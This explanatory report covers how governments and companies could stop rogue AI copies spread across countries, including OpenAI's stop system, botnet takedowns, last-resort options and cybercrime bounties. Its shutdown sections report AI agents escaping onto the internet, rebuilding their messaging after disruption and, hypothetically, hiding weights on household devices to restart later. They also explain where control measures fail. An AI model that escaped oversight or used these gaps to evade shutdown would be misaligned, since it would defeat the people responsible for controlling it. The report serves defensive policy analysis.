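In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters. It ruled that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights. Many lawyers think the same duty applies to computers on a state's territory, so a state that knew about a harmful server would have to take reasonable steps to stop it, but would not have to guarantee success.

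France, Germany and the Netherlands have accepted that a binding duty of this kind applies online. The United States, Britain and Israel have argued that it is not customary law, because too few states have acted as though they were legally bound by it. In 2015 a UN group of government experts recommended, as a voluntary norm, that states should not knowingly let their territory be used for unlawful cyber acts. The sceptical governments host many of the world's technology companies or run extensive cyber operations, so they have reasons to avoid a duty that other countries could invoke against them.

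Even the stricter view leaves a large gap, because the duty depends on what the state knows. Most supporters don't think a state has to monitor every network in its territory, so the United States would not have breached the duty in June 2026 merely because an OpenAI agent entered an Australian server. Once the victim sends a credible warning with an internet address and a description of the harm, a government that could easily have the server disconnected but chooses not to is in a much weaker legal position.

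The disagreement matters most for safe havens. If the duty is binding, a government that knowingly ignores a rogue system has broken international law, and a victim state may be entitled to take countermeasures, possibly including shutting down the copies itself. If the duty is only a voluntary norm, the victim state has to wait until the danger is grave enough to plead necessity, and by then the system may have spread to several more countries.

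## How can copies in several countries be shut down?

A shutdown gets harder as more people have to take part. One engineer can stop an agent that runs on its developer's computers. Stopping copies on rented servers in four countries requires cooperation from at least four hosting companies, and probably several police forces. If copies have spread so widely that investigators can't list them all, the remaining options would also cut off hospitals, banks and telephones.

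### Stopping a system on its developer's computers

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping AI models on its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a job stops producing output within 35 seconds of the decision to intervene.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng, describes how OpenAI's Control Room stops jobs. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and they can raise an alarm or pause a job themselves. To stop a job, they send its identity number to Control Room. The job needs permission each time it asks the model for more output, so its next request fails. This can take up to 35 seconds because of a cache, a temporary store of earlier permissions, which OpenAI is trying to eliminate. If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it,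 all requests fail by default, so an agent couldn't keep itself running just by disabling it. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, but its public services have separate arrangements.

That is a big improvement on September, when an agent reportedly reached the internet from a training environment and ran for two and a half hours, more than 250 times as long (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access.

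But the 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitor triggers the switch. In AISI's July test, a faster switch would have saved less than an hour, while a monitor watching the agents could have saved days.

Stopping the model also leaves in place whatever the agent has already set up. Programs it started on outside servers keep running, and accounts it opened stay open. The developer still has to review the agent's records and warn the owners of every outside system it accessed. Control Room has no effect on weights that somebody has copied to another computer, because that copy would not need its permission to run.

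A government order to halt a system takes time, though perhaps not much. In June the US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5, according to an Axios report that *The Law of Stop* cites.

### How police take down networks of infected computers

Copies on other people's computers require a different method. Police and security companies have developed one over nearly twenty years of fighting botnets, which are networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. In a takedown, they cut the harmful software off from the servers, domain names and accounts it depends on. Wherever they are, infected computers have to locate the source of their commands, and most takedowns aim to prevent that.

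Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, infected millions of Windows computers. Each copy used the date to calculate 250 domain names a day and looked for instructions there. The worm's creators had to register only one of those names to reach the copies, so defenders had to block them all. In February 2009 Microsoft announced a coalition, later known as the Conficker Working Group. It included security firms, university researchers, ICANN (the body that coordinates domain names worldwide) and several registries, which manage endings such as .com and China's .cn. The group calculated each day's names in advance and registered or blocked them first.

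In March the worm's authors released a version that would generate 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April, using the endings of more than 100 countries and territories. The group had less than four weeks to persuade registries around the world to help. Many had no legal duty to do so, but most agreed, and the worm's authors largely lost the use of the domain names. But the new version could also pass files directly between infected machines, and in April it used this route to install spam software and a fake antivirus program on some of them. The group did not remove the worm from infected computers, and hundreds of thousands still carried it a decade later.

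GameOver Zeus, malware that stole banking passwords, had infected between 500,000 and a million computers by 2014. Seizing one server could not stop it, because the infected machines passed instructions to one another. In January 2013 security researchers redirected about 99 per cent of the network to their own server. But they missed a small set of machines with a separate connection to the criminals, who used it to send out an update and regained control of the network within about two weeks.

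The successful operation, in 2014, involved about a dozen countries, including the United States, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and Ukraine, and companies such as Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Dell SecureWorks. On 7 May Ukrainian authorities seized and copied command servers in Kyiv and Donetsk. An American court approved the main plan on 28 May, and the partners began the joint action two days later. They gave infected machines false lists of other machines in the network, which directed them to a server under American control, and took over the network's backup domain names. The court had no power over Russia's registry, so American internet providers blocked the backup names ending in .ru.

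By mid-July the number of infected computers had fallen by 31 per cent, and the criminals had not regained the old network. But on 10 July, six weeks after the operation began, researchers found a rebuilt version of the malware in circulation. The United States had charged the alleged leader, Evgeniy Bogachev, but could not arrest him because he was in Russia.

The police who took down Emotet, a network of infected computers run by criminals, also removed the malware from those computers. German investigators had worked on the case since August 2018, and two of the network's three main servers were in the Netherlands. In late January 2021 police in eight countries acted together: the Netherlands, Germany, France, Lithuania, Britain, Ukraine, the United States and Canada. They took control of the servers and used Emotet's own update channel to send the infected computers a file made by German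 police. The file cut the link to the criminals at once and removed Emotet three months later, which gave owners time to look for other malware that Emotet had installed. In November 2021 the criminals began rebuilding the network through computers already infected with TrickBot, another piece of malware.

Since May 2024, European and American police have carried out repeated rounds of takedowns in Operation Endgame. The first round took down more than 100 servers in three days and led to four arrests, and further rounds followed in 2025. Repeating the takedowns makes sense because a self-copying network shrinks only if authorities keep removing a large enough share of its copies each week.

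### A takedown of AI copies on rented servers

Botnet methods would work best against copies on rented servers, because each copy has a host, an account and some means of payment. Suppose the agent in the hospital example has rented servers in Finland and in a fifth country. A takedown might go like this:

1. Investigators use the hospitals' logs and the Finnish host's records to list the agent's servers, payment accounts and any account with a model provider. They ask each company to preserve its data and not to alert the customer.
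2. The countries agree on a time.
3. At that time, each host disconnects its servers from the network and pauses them. A paused virtual server can keep its memory, so the host doesn't have to choose between stopping the agent and saving the evidence.
4. Banks freeze the money, and the model provider cancels the agent's access.
5. The hosts share what they know about the accounts, so that they can recognise the agent if it tries to sign up again.
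6. The hospitals fix the flaw the agent used and change every password it could have seen.

Shutting down every copy at the same time matters because any copy that survives can restart the others, as the surviving one per cent of GameOver Zeus did. A takedown can begin with voluntary help, as it did with Conficker. Most hosting companies forbid hacking in their terms of service, so they can suspend an account before a court rules. Authorities then need formal orders mainly for hosts that refuse.

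Freezing payments can also work against criminals who use cryptocurrency. When the FBI and its partners took down the Qakbot botnet in 2023, they seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency. A similar loss would disrupt an AI system that has to pay weekly rent for its servers sooner than it would a criminal with savings.

The hardest choice is when to act. The Emotet case took more than two years to prepare, while the longest chain of copies in the Palisade test crossed four countries in under three hours. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", the short period when a capable system has escaped but still depends on a few identifiable computers. During this window, authorities should probably stop every copy they know about immediately, even if they miss some. Once a system has spread widely, partial action mostly warns the remaining copies, so it may be worth spending a few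 days mapping them first. Even then, investigators could hardly wait while the agent was locking doctors out of patients' records.

Governments could find the hardware more easily if they already knew where the suitable chips were. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates how ready various controls are. It is by three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI. The paper is about halting dangerous AI work in general, but a rogue system would need the same chips.

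| Control | Technical readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments through makers and distributors | High |
| Inspecting data centres | High |
| Restricting chips at the data centre, for instance with kill switches | High |
| Concentrating AI chips in a few registered data centres | Medium |
| Chips that report their own location | Low |
| Limits on use built into the chips | Low |
| Monitoring consumer computers | Low |

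A "high" rating means only that no technical obstacle remains, but a country still has to let the inspectors in. The low rating for consumer computers is a problem if small models learn to spread between household devices such as TV boxes, which a register of data centres wouldn't include.

### Why an AI system could be harder to take down than a botnet

Most infected computers in a botnet do little without orders. After the working group took away Conficker's domain names, millions of machines still carried the worm but mostly did no harm. An AI copy with its own weights makes its own decisions, so it keeps working after it is cut off from the other copies. Cutting off communication, the most effective measure against Conficker and GameOver Zeus, would therefore be much weaker against AI. Authorities would have to reach each copy, or at least the chips, power or network connection it uses.

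An agent that pays for access to a commercial model is an exception, because it depends on the provider much as a botnet depends on its command server.

An AI system might also adapt faster. Conficker's creators took a few weeks to answer the working group with a new version, because people had to write it. An agent can try another route as soon as the first one fails. In July, new runs of OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message system in less than a day. Defenders can still use the kind of carelessness that gave away the agents on the German wiki, but it may not last.

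Sending false information may work on AI agents too. The OpenAI agents relied on messages from one another, and left them in places where other programs could read and write. Investigators who found such a place could monitor it to count the copies, or post messages that led the copies to servers under police control. Nobody has publicly tried this against a rogue system. A capable agent might spot the deception, and police would need to be sure they weren't directing it towards new victims.

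Police could remove the Emotet malware because it installed whatever its update channel sent. A downloaded open-weight model has no such channel, so there is no obvious equivalent for removing its copies.

No takedown can reach weights on a disconnected drive. They do no harm while the drive is unplugged, but somebody could start the model again years later. If the model has been widely downloaded, searching for every stored copy would be pointless. Investigators would do better to look for the agent's own instructions and memory, which distinguish a rogue copy from a harmless one. However, these files are small and easy to hide.

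### What if there are too many copies to find?

Gruetzemacher sorts emergency measures into three classes. Class 0 measures disrupt at most a single data centre. Class 1 measures restrict important infrastructure, for example by shutting down a cloud company's servers across a region or cutting parts of the network. Class 2 measures are widespread shutdowns of power and industrial production, where catastrophic damage is accepted to prevent something even worse.

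The framework also separates accidents from systems that actively resist control. For accidents, such as trading agents that trigger each other faster than people can follow, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers. American stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut themselves down when they leave safe limits. These mechanisms can be reset quickly, so a false alarm does fairly little harm. For systems that resist, the framework calls for deliberate escalation. Each harsher step needs approval from more senior officials and stays in force until somebody has verified that the threat is gone.

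The distinction is sensible, but authorities may not know which kind of incident they face until it is well under way. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no evident plan to escape human control, but they would have looked to the company much like a system that was resisting.

There is also a gap between Class 0 and Class 1. Gruetzemacher expects a sharp jump from problems that one data centre can contain to those that need much broader restrictions, and thinks authorities are unlikely to need to restrict only two or three centres. The Palisade chain is a counterexample, at least in a test, because four hosts could have removed all its copies without disturbing the wider network. Botnet takedowns have dealt with far larger numbers in the same targeted way. Governments would be wise to plan for this middle case in detail, because it is the most likely next step beyond the incidents of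 2026, all of which the developer or tester could end on its own computers.

### Three last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), considers an AI system that has already spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat to people or governments. It examines three options that a government could in principle carry out alone and quickly: shutting down the global internet, setting off nuclear explosions high above the Earth to destroy electronics, and releasing specialised AI against the rogue system. A Vox article on the research, *How to kill a rogue AI*, reports that all three have mixed chances of success and carry a significant risk of collateral damage.

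**Shutting down the internet.** A government can cut its own country off from the internet if it controls the main carriers. Egypt did so in January 2011, when most of the country's connections went down within hours and stayed down for about five days. A global shutdown is far more difficult because, according to Vox, the internet has too many cables and too much redundancy. It consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, and routers redirect traffic when one of them fails.

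The two obvious shortcuts, interfering with internet routing and disabling the domain name system, would not completely cut off the copies. Routing depends on messages that networks exchange to show which addresses they can reach. If someone interfered with these messages, operators could restore the correct routes or ignore faulty ones. The domain name system translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses, and software that already has the numerical address can connect without looking up the name.

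Gruetzemacher argues that a partial shutdown could still disrupt a rogue system, though its copies would probably keep spreading in places that remained connected. Disconnected copies would also keep running as long as they had power, but they could no longer attack distant computers, pay rent or coordinate. The people hunting them would lose similar abilities, including the means to send out security fixes.

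A nuclear explosion above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage power lines and electronics over a wide area. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The explosion put out some street lights in Hawaii, roughly 1,400 kilometres away, and its radiation later disabled several satellites.

The strong early part of a nuclear electromagnetic pulse travels in straight lines, so an explosion at an altitude of 400 kilometres can reach only the ground within its line of sight, a circle with a radius of about 2,200 kilometres that covers around 3 per cent of the Earth's surface. Covering all the land would take at least ten explosions even if the circles fitted together perfectly, and in practice many more, because the circles would have to overlap and the pulse is uneven. Some shielded equipment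 would survive, and so might unplugged drives holding the AI's weights. The attack would most reliably damage the power grid, which people also depend on. Other nuclear states might also mistake it for the start of a war.

Gruetzemacher summarises two proposals by Vermeer for using AI against a rogue AI. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for the rogue system on the computers it had spread to and destroy it. "Digital vermin" would multiply quickly and use up the computing power the rogue system needs, which might also expose it. Vermeer is unsure whether the vermin could compete well enough.

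A program built to hunt a rogue AI system would probably need as much freedom as the system itself. It would have to enter computers without their owners' permission, in countries that had not agreed, and its makers might then be unable to recall it. A much simpler hunting program went wrong in 2003, when someone released Welchia, a worm that removed another worm called Blaster and installed Microsoft's fix for the flaw both used. Welchia's traffic disrupted Air Canada's check-in and a US Navy network. Gruetzemacher thinks hunting programs would be more useful for finding what was left of a rogue system after the authorities had contained it. That seems the better use, since defenders would have time to test the program and could limit it to networks whose owners had agreed.

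### The harm to everyone else

An emergency order to cut off even one telecommunications carrier could do serious harm. It would have much the same effects as the network failure at Rogers, one of Canada's largest carriers, on 8 July 2022, except that the authorities could warn hospitals first. A faulty update shut down Rogers' network for about a day and left more than 12 million customers without service. Some people could not reach emergency services. Interac, the national debit card system, stopped working for many shops, and hospitals had trouble contacting staff. Rogers' engineers relied on the company's own network to talk to one another, which slowed the repair.

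The table sets the main measures against the harm they would probably do. The classes are Gruetzemacher's where the framework gives one.

| Measure | Class | Likely harm to hospitals, payments and communications | Who would have to act or agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer stops its own system | 0 | Little, unless hospitals or banks rely on the same model | The developer, or its government by order |
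| Hosts and banks suspend the system's accounts | Not clearly covered | Little if the accounts are the right ones | Each company, or its government if it refuses |
| Closing one data centre | 0 | Every customer there loses service, possibly including hospitals | The owner or the local government |
| Closing a cloud region or cutting a national network | 1 | Failed card payments, lost access to records, missed emergency calls | The companies and the national government |
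| Global internet shutdown | 1 | The same failures almost everywhere, with slower repairs | Network operators and governments in nearly every country |
| Cutting power over a wide area | 2 | Hospitals on generators, then shortages of water, food and medicine | Grid operators and national leaders |
| Nuclear electromagnetic pulse | 2 | Lasting damage to the grid and to medical and telephone equipment | One nuclear-armed state could act alone |

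The measures near the top of the table do little harm and need the agreement of only a few companies, so authorities should use them early, even on incomplete evidence. A host that suspends the wrong account can restore it within minutes. The measures at the bottom could kill more people than most imaginable AI incidents. Gruetzemacher would require extremely high confidence and approval at the highest political level before any Class 2 action, but accepts that such confidence may be hard to get quickly. Leaders might therefore have to decide when they know least. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise that put players in that position. Acting as the US National Security Council, they had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

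The last row is also worrying because one government could take the most destructive measure alone, while most harsh measures require many governments to cooperate. If states can't arrange a joint takedown, one of them may eventually lose patience and take that measure.

People can also fail to use a stop mechanism that works. *The Law of Stop* describes the death of a man whose clothes caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. For more than twenty minutes, passengers walked past a marked stop button that anyone was allowed to press. The paper contrasts this with the opposite mistake, pressing the button for no reason and injuring people with the sudden halt. A junior employee at a hosting company could make either error. An employee who fears being blamed for cutting off a paying customer will probably wait for a manager, so hosts need to set rules in advance on who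 may disconnect a server at night and to protect anyone who does so in good faith.

### When is it safe to reconnect?

If authorities reconnect networks too early, dormant copies could restart. In an example from Gruetzemacher, a small program left behind by the system monitors the news. When governments start lifting restrictions, it reassembles weights hidden in pieces on household devices. Current models have shown nothing like this degree of planning, but botnets such as Emotet have returned by simpler means.

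None of the 40 laws, standards and policies that Perez examined fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when a system may run again. The Fable 5 case is a small precedent for restarting a system, because Anthropic restored access in stages and released the model worldwide only once its new filter was ready. Gruetzemacher suggests a similar approach for data centres, which would restart in a "safe mode" for checks before returning to normal work.

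After a wider shutdown, authorities could first check and reconnect the machines used by hospitals, emergency lines and payment networks. They could leave rented AI chips until last, because a capable copy would most likely need those chips to start again, and hospitals can manage without most of them for a while.

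## Have rewards for wanted people and cybercriminals worked?

The 2014 takedown of the GameOver Zeus botnet left its alleged leader, Evgeniy Bogachev, free in Russia. In February 2015 the US State Department offered up to $3 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction, the largest American reward for a cybercriminal at the time. Nobody is known to have collected it.

A bounty is a reward promised in advance to whoever delivers a stated result. The US government has paid hundreds of millions of dollars in bounties, mostly in cases involving terrorists and drug traffickers. Its offers for hackers have grown very large but have produced few publicly visible results.

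### From offer to payment

The State Department runs two programmes that cover hacking. Rewards for Justice began in 1984 as a counter-terrorism programme and now also covers hackers who work for foreign governments. The Transnational Organized Crime Rewards Program dates from 2013 and covers criminal groups, including ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand money to release them. Both operate under the same law, the U.S. Code's *Department of State rewards program*, which caps most rewards at $25 million, with exceptions for terrorism.

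The law lets the department pay some rewards without an arrest. The department can pay for the identity or location of a gang's leader, or of a hacker acting for a foreign government, and for information that disrupts a gang's finances. An informant could therefore earn money by revealing where a gang leader lives, even if the local police refuse to act. Rewards for ordinary gang members usually require an arrest or conviction, which can happen in any country. The Bogachev offer was stricter and required his arrest or conviction.

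*Transnational Organized Crime Rewards Program (TOCRP) Program Overview* (2023), a set of partly censored internal papers from the US State Department, describes how the department offers and pays rewards. A US agency or embassy nominates a target. An interagency committee must agree on the target and the sum, and the secretary of state gives final approval. After an informant's information leads to an arrest or conviction, an agency or embassy may ask the department to pay the informant, and the committee considers that request too. The attorney general must agree if US federal courts could try the case. The secretary must personally approve any reward above $100,000.

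Informants have little control over this process, because an official must request the payment and no court can review the secretary's decision. Offers are also for "up to" a certain sum. According to Michigan Public's *Will Luigi Mangione's tipster get the $60K reward* (2024), the department considers how useful the information was, how serious the threat was, how much risk the informant took and how fully they cooperated.

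Almost anyone can qualify for a reward, because the law excludes only American or foreign officials who supply the information as part of their job. Members of the gang are eligible, but the law doesn't protect them from prosecution.

Since 2021, informants have been able to contact Rewards for Justice through the Tor network, which Fortune (2021) reported as a way to protect people who identify hackers. The Daily Hodl (2021), a cryptocurrency news site, quoted the State Department as saying it might relocate informants and pay them in cryptocurrency. Cryptocurrency could help an informant whose bank would notice a large transfer from the US government. The department must notify two congressional committees at least 15 days before paying in cryptocurrency, and it reports every payment to Congress, in secret if necessary.

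Rewards for Justice says it has paid more than $250 million to over 125 people, an average of about $2 million each. By January 2019, the older narcotics programme, which the organised-crime programme was designed to complement, had paid more than $130 million to 129 people and reported 73 traffickers brought to justice. A later department statement on the website of the ATF, the US firearms agency, gives combined figures for the narcotics and organised-crime programmes of more than $155 million paid and over 75 offenders brought to justice.

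These totals show that informants do get paid, but not how many of the offenders police would have caught anyway, how many offers drew no useful tip, or how much of the money was for information about hackers. The department rarely announces payments, so someone may have been paid for information about a particular hacker even if no payment was made public.

### Microsoft's offers for malware authors

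Private rewards for malware authors came before the government's. In November 2003 Microsoft set up a $5 million fund and offered $250,000 each for whoever wrote Blaster and Sobig, two programs that had spread to Windows computers worldwide that summer. In January 2004 it made a similar offer for the author of a version of MyDoom.

The fund's one clear success came that spring. The Sasser worm appeared at the end of April 2004 and disrupted organisations as far apart as the British coastguard and an Australian railway. On 5 May, people who knew its author approached Microsoft's office in Germany and asked whether there was a reward. Microsoft had not advertised one for Sasser, but agreed to pay up to $250,000 if their information led to a conviction. Its staff checked the informants' technical details and passed the case to the police. Two days later, German police arrested Sven Jaschan,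 an 18-year-old student, at his family's home in Lower Saxony.

A German court gave Jaschan a suspended sentence in July 2005, and Microsoft said it would split the $250,000 between two informants, who had waited fourteen months. The money probably mattered, since the informants asked about it before sharing what they knew, and police seem unlikely to have found Jaschan within a week without them. But the reward needed no publicity campaign, because the informants already knew who he was and had heard that Microsoft paid for such information.

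In February 2009, Microsoft offered the same sum for the creators of Conficker, and in July 2011 it did so for the operators of the Rustock spam network. Neither offer led to a publicly known arrest.

| Target | Offer | Result publicly linked to the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of Blaster and Sobig (2003) | $250,000 each | None known |
| Author of MyDoom.B (2004) | $250,000 | None known |
| Author of Sasser (2004) | $250,000 | Arrest in two days, conviction, two informants rewarded |
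| Authors of Conficker (2009) | $250,000 | None known |
| Operators of Rustock (2011) | $250,000 | None known |
| Evgeniy Bogachev (2015) | $3 million | None known |
| REvil gang (2021) | $10 million for leaders, $5 million for others | None known |
| Conti gang (2022) | $10 million for leaders, $5 million for others | None known |
| ALPHV/BlackCat gang (2024) | $10 million for leaders, $5 million for others | None known |

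The biggest offers in the table are 40 times what Microsoft paid over Sasser. Governments save rewards that large for the hardest cases, so the comparison doesn't show that larger rewards work less well. Jaschan was a teenager living with his family in a country whose police wanted to catch him. The gangs were professional criminals, and many of their members lived in countries that would not help.

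### Suspects whose own country protects them

Most of the large American offers are for people in Russia. In October 2026, the rewards for 13 Russians accused of cybercrime totalled more than $100 million, according to Lenta.ru's *В США пообещали миллионы долларов за данные о якобы российских хакерах* (2026), which cites the news agency RIA Novosti. Three months earlier, the State Department had offered $10 million for the whereabouts of Alexander Volosovik, Kirill Zatolokin and Yulia Pankova, all from St Petersburg. They are accused of managing computer infrastructure that others used for ransomware attacks, according to *United States Offers $10 Million Reward for Three Russian Hackers* (Morales, 2026).

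China presents the same difficulty. Cluley's *$10 million bounty offered for Chinese Hafnium hacker* describes a reward offered in October 2026 for the whereabouts of Zhang Yu, whom the United States accuses of being a key figure in the state-sponsored hacking group Hafnium.

Suspects are out of reach when their home government refuses both to extradite and to prosecute them. Russia's constitution forbids extraditing its own citizens, and Chinese law has a similar ban. Germany and Ukraine have such bans too, though Germany allows exceptions, mainly for other EU countries, but both have acted against suspects at home. Jaschan never faced an American court because Germany tried him itself. In November 2026, Ukrainian police and the FBI arrested four suspected members of a gang that had extorted $40.5 million from at least 28 companies (Markovic, 2026, *Ukraine arrests key members of ransomware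 gang that extorted $40.5 million*).

Russia has occasionally prosecuted suspected cybercriminals. In January 2022, two months after the United States announced its REvil reward, Russia's security service detained 14 people it linked to the gang. It said it had acted on information from American authorities. The two governments were then in a crisis over Russia's troop build-up near Ukraine, but a cybercrime channel they had opened after a June 2021 summit was still working. Nothing public suggests that a paid informant was involved. In late 2024 Russian prosecutors also charged Mikhail Matveev, for whom the United States had offered up to $10 million the year before, but no link to the reward is known.

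Suspects who travel are easier to catch. By the time Law (2021) reported the REvil offer in November 2021, Polish police had arrested Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian member of the gang, as he crossed the border. The United States offered $2.5 million for Volodymyr Kadariya in August 2024, at about the time it obtained the extradition of his alleged associate, Maksim Silnikau (Cybersecurity Help, *US offers $2.5M reward for information on hacker*, 2024). In both cases, ordinary police work led to an arrest, and the reward was for suspects still at large. Because the easier suspects are often in custody before anyone offers money, the record of rewards looks worse than it should.

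Some offers are too recent to judge. In September 2025 the State Department offered up to $10 million for Volodymyr Tymoshchuk, a Ukrainian accused of ransomware attacks, and up to $1 million for other leaders (Pigott, 2025, *Reward Offers Of Up To $11 Million*).

### Would a gang member sell out the others?

Rewards seem well suited to ransomware gangs because many of their members have reasons to fall out. The leaders supply the software, and partners called affiliates break into companies and take a share of each ransom. In 2021, a Conti affiliate who was angry about his pay leaked the gang's operating manuals, according to the security company Sophos. He did so without a reward, months before the State Department offered one for information about the gang (Dissent, 2022, *Reward Offers for Information to Bring Conti Ransomware Variant Co-Conspirators to Justice*).

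Rewards had an even better chance of working against the ALPHV gang. In February 2024 the United States offered up to $10 million for the gang's leaders and up to $5 million for other participants, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *U.S. State Department combats cybercrime with million-dollar reward offers*. Within weeks, an affiliate attacked Change Healthcare, which handles payments for much of American medicine. The company paid about $22 million, and the affiliate complained on a criminal forum that ALPHV's leaders had kept all of it. An insider now had a grievance and a large reward was on offer, but no arrest of the leaders followed.

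The affiliate may not have known the leaders' real names, since gang members often know each other only by aliases. He would also have had to admit a serious crime to a government that had not promised him immunity. An informant in his position might value a promise not to prosecute more than a few extra million dollars.

### A bounty open to everyone

Fortinet, an American security company, and Crime Stoppers International, a charity that supports anonymous tip lines, have launched a programme that pays members of the public for information about cybercriminals (Mitchell, 2025, *Fortinet & Crime Stoppers launch global cybercrime bounty scheme*). Fortinet Japan's *サイバー犯罪を阻止するための強力なインセンティブ「サイバー犯罪懸賞金プログラム」* (2026) lists researchers, ethical hackers and business owners among the people Fortinet hopes will report.

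The first target, announced in July 2026, is INC Ransom, a Russian-speaking gang that has attacked more than 800 organisations, many of them hospitals. *Кто выдаст хакеров INC Ransom* (Antipov, 2026) gives the terms. The reward is up to $22,000, of which the charity keeps a fifth for administration, so an informant can receive at most $17,600. Tips can be anonymous, but informants must prove their identity to be paid. A panel must also confirm that the tip directly contributed to an arrest, a search, the disabling of the gang's servers or a similar result. Payment may take months or years.

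Fortinet checks each tip against its own data before passing it to the police. Derek Manky, who leads the company's threat intelligence work, told theCUBE (2026) that unchecked tips can waste a great deal of police time. Any open reward has this problem, so having a company with good data sort the tips is probably the programme's most useful feature.

Manky did not report any arrests or payments from the bounty, though it had been running for only days. SiliconANGLE's *Fortinet targets cybercrime accountability gap with human intelligence and bounty program* (2026), an article about an interview Fortinet sponsored, reports more than 2,000 arrests and about $200 million recovered, but those figures belong to Cybercrime Atlas, an older project in which more than 70 volunteers map criminal networks for the police. If anything, its results are evidence for organised cooperation without bounties.

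The bounty is too small to tempt many insiders, since an affiliate can make far more from one successful attack. It may suit a researcher who has already found something useful. But under the rules, people are not supposed to investigate the gang themselves or try to enter its servers, which is how some of the best information is found. In January 2026 the security firm Cyber Centaurs, which was working with law enforcement, announced that it had gained access to INC's backup storage and recovered data belonging to 12 victims. Most people who see the bounty do not work with law enforcement.

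### What research says about the money itself

It is hard to tell whether a reward prompted someone to call, because police usually announce it together with a name, a photograph and an appeal for help. Rewards also tend to accompany more determined investigations, which makes them look more effective than they are, and more difficult cases, which makes them look less effective.

The FBI says it has caught or located 501 people from its Ten Most Wanted list since 1950, 163 of them (about a third) as a direct result of help from the public. It recently raised the reward for people on the list from up to $250,000 to up to $1 million. Help from the public on this scale shows that publicity and rewards together are useful, but some of those people might have helped without a reward.

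There is good evidence that publicity alone helps police catch fugitives. Thomas Miles's *Estimating the Effect of America's Most Wanted* (2005) compared how quickly police caught fugitives before and after the television programme featured them, and found that an appearance substantially raised the chance of capture. A reward that leads newspapers to print a suspect's photograph might therefore help even if nobody wants the money.

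Figures from Texas give a rough idea of how often rewards are paid. Police there arrested 65 people from the state's most-wanted lists in 2025 and paid a total of $41,000 to 11 anonymous informants, according to the Texas Department of Public Safety's *Texas’ Most Wanted Program Captures 65 Fugitives in 2025* (2026). Most of the arrests evidently needed no paid tip, and the tips that were paid for were cheap, at an average of under $4,000 per informant.

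The size of the reward seems to matter less than one might expect. Arthur Lurigio, a criminologist who helped evaluate Crime Stoppers early on, told WUSF (2019) that informants cared more about getting a reward than about the exact sum. The head of Crime Stoppers USA said in the same report that larger offers can bring in more tips but do not lead to more payouts, and that some local programmes pay only 15 to 20 per cent of the rewards available. Lurigio also cautioned that nobody can tell how much the rewards contribute, because informants are anonymous.

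Studies of bail and whistleblowing have better comparisons. *The Fugitive* (Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, 2004) compared felony defendants in large American counties who were released on a promise to return to court with those whose return was guaranteed by a bail company. The company would lose money if a defendant ran, so it had good reason to hire a bounty hunter. Among otherwise similar defendants, those guaranteed by a bail company were 28 per cent less likely to miss court and, if they did miss it, 53 per cent less likely to stay at large for long.

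That is a large effect, though bail companies choose their customers and may avoid people who seem likely to run. Bounty hunters are also professionals, and most American states allow them to make arrests. Ordinary informants don't have this power, and bounty hunters lose it outside the United States. In 1981 two American bounty hunters seized a fugitive outside his home in Toronto and took him to Florida. Canada charged them with kidnapping, and an American court approved the extradition of one of them.

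Whistleblowers are a closer match for gang insiders, because they also have inside knowledge and take a risk by revealing it. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). In health care, where the government is a major customer, employees who report fraud against the government can often claim 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14 per cent elsewhere. Health care differs from other industries in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

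*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), by Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, partly answers that objection. It compares parts of the United States where court rulings had made the same kind of reward more or less attractive. Stronger incentives led to more whistleblower lawsuits, and a larger share of them ended in a settlement. If the money had mainly attracted weak claims, that share should have fallen.

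The whistleblowing results are the best evidence that money by itself can get people to reveal hidden information. But they come from a country with working courts and a system that gives informants a legal claim to a share. Someone who informs on a ransomware gang has no such claim. A fairer test of police rewards would be to publicise similar cases in the same way and offer money for a randomly chosen half of them. No such trial for cybercriminals is publicly known.

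### Trust, fear and the ability to act

Even a generous reward fails if people don't expect to receive it or to be safe afterwards. Philadelphia advertises $20,000 for information that solves a murder, but NBC10 Philadelphia found that only 39 people received or shared a payment between 2017 and August 2023, and that the city had turned down some who seemed to qualify. In August 2026 the FBI set a minimum reward of $25,000 for more than 50 unsolved deaths and disappearances in Native American communities. *FBI sets $25,000 minimum reward for dozens of unsolved Indian Country cases* (Raza, 2026) quotes relatives and experts who said that fear of retaliation and distrust of the government might still keep witnesses silent. Dyck and colleagues found that 82 per cent of the named employees who exposed fraud lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

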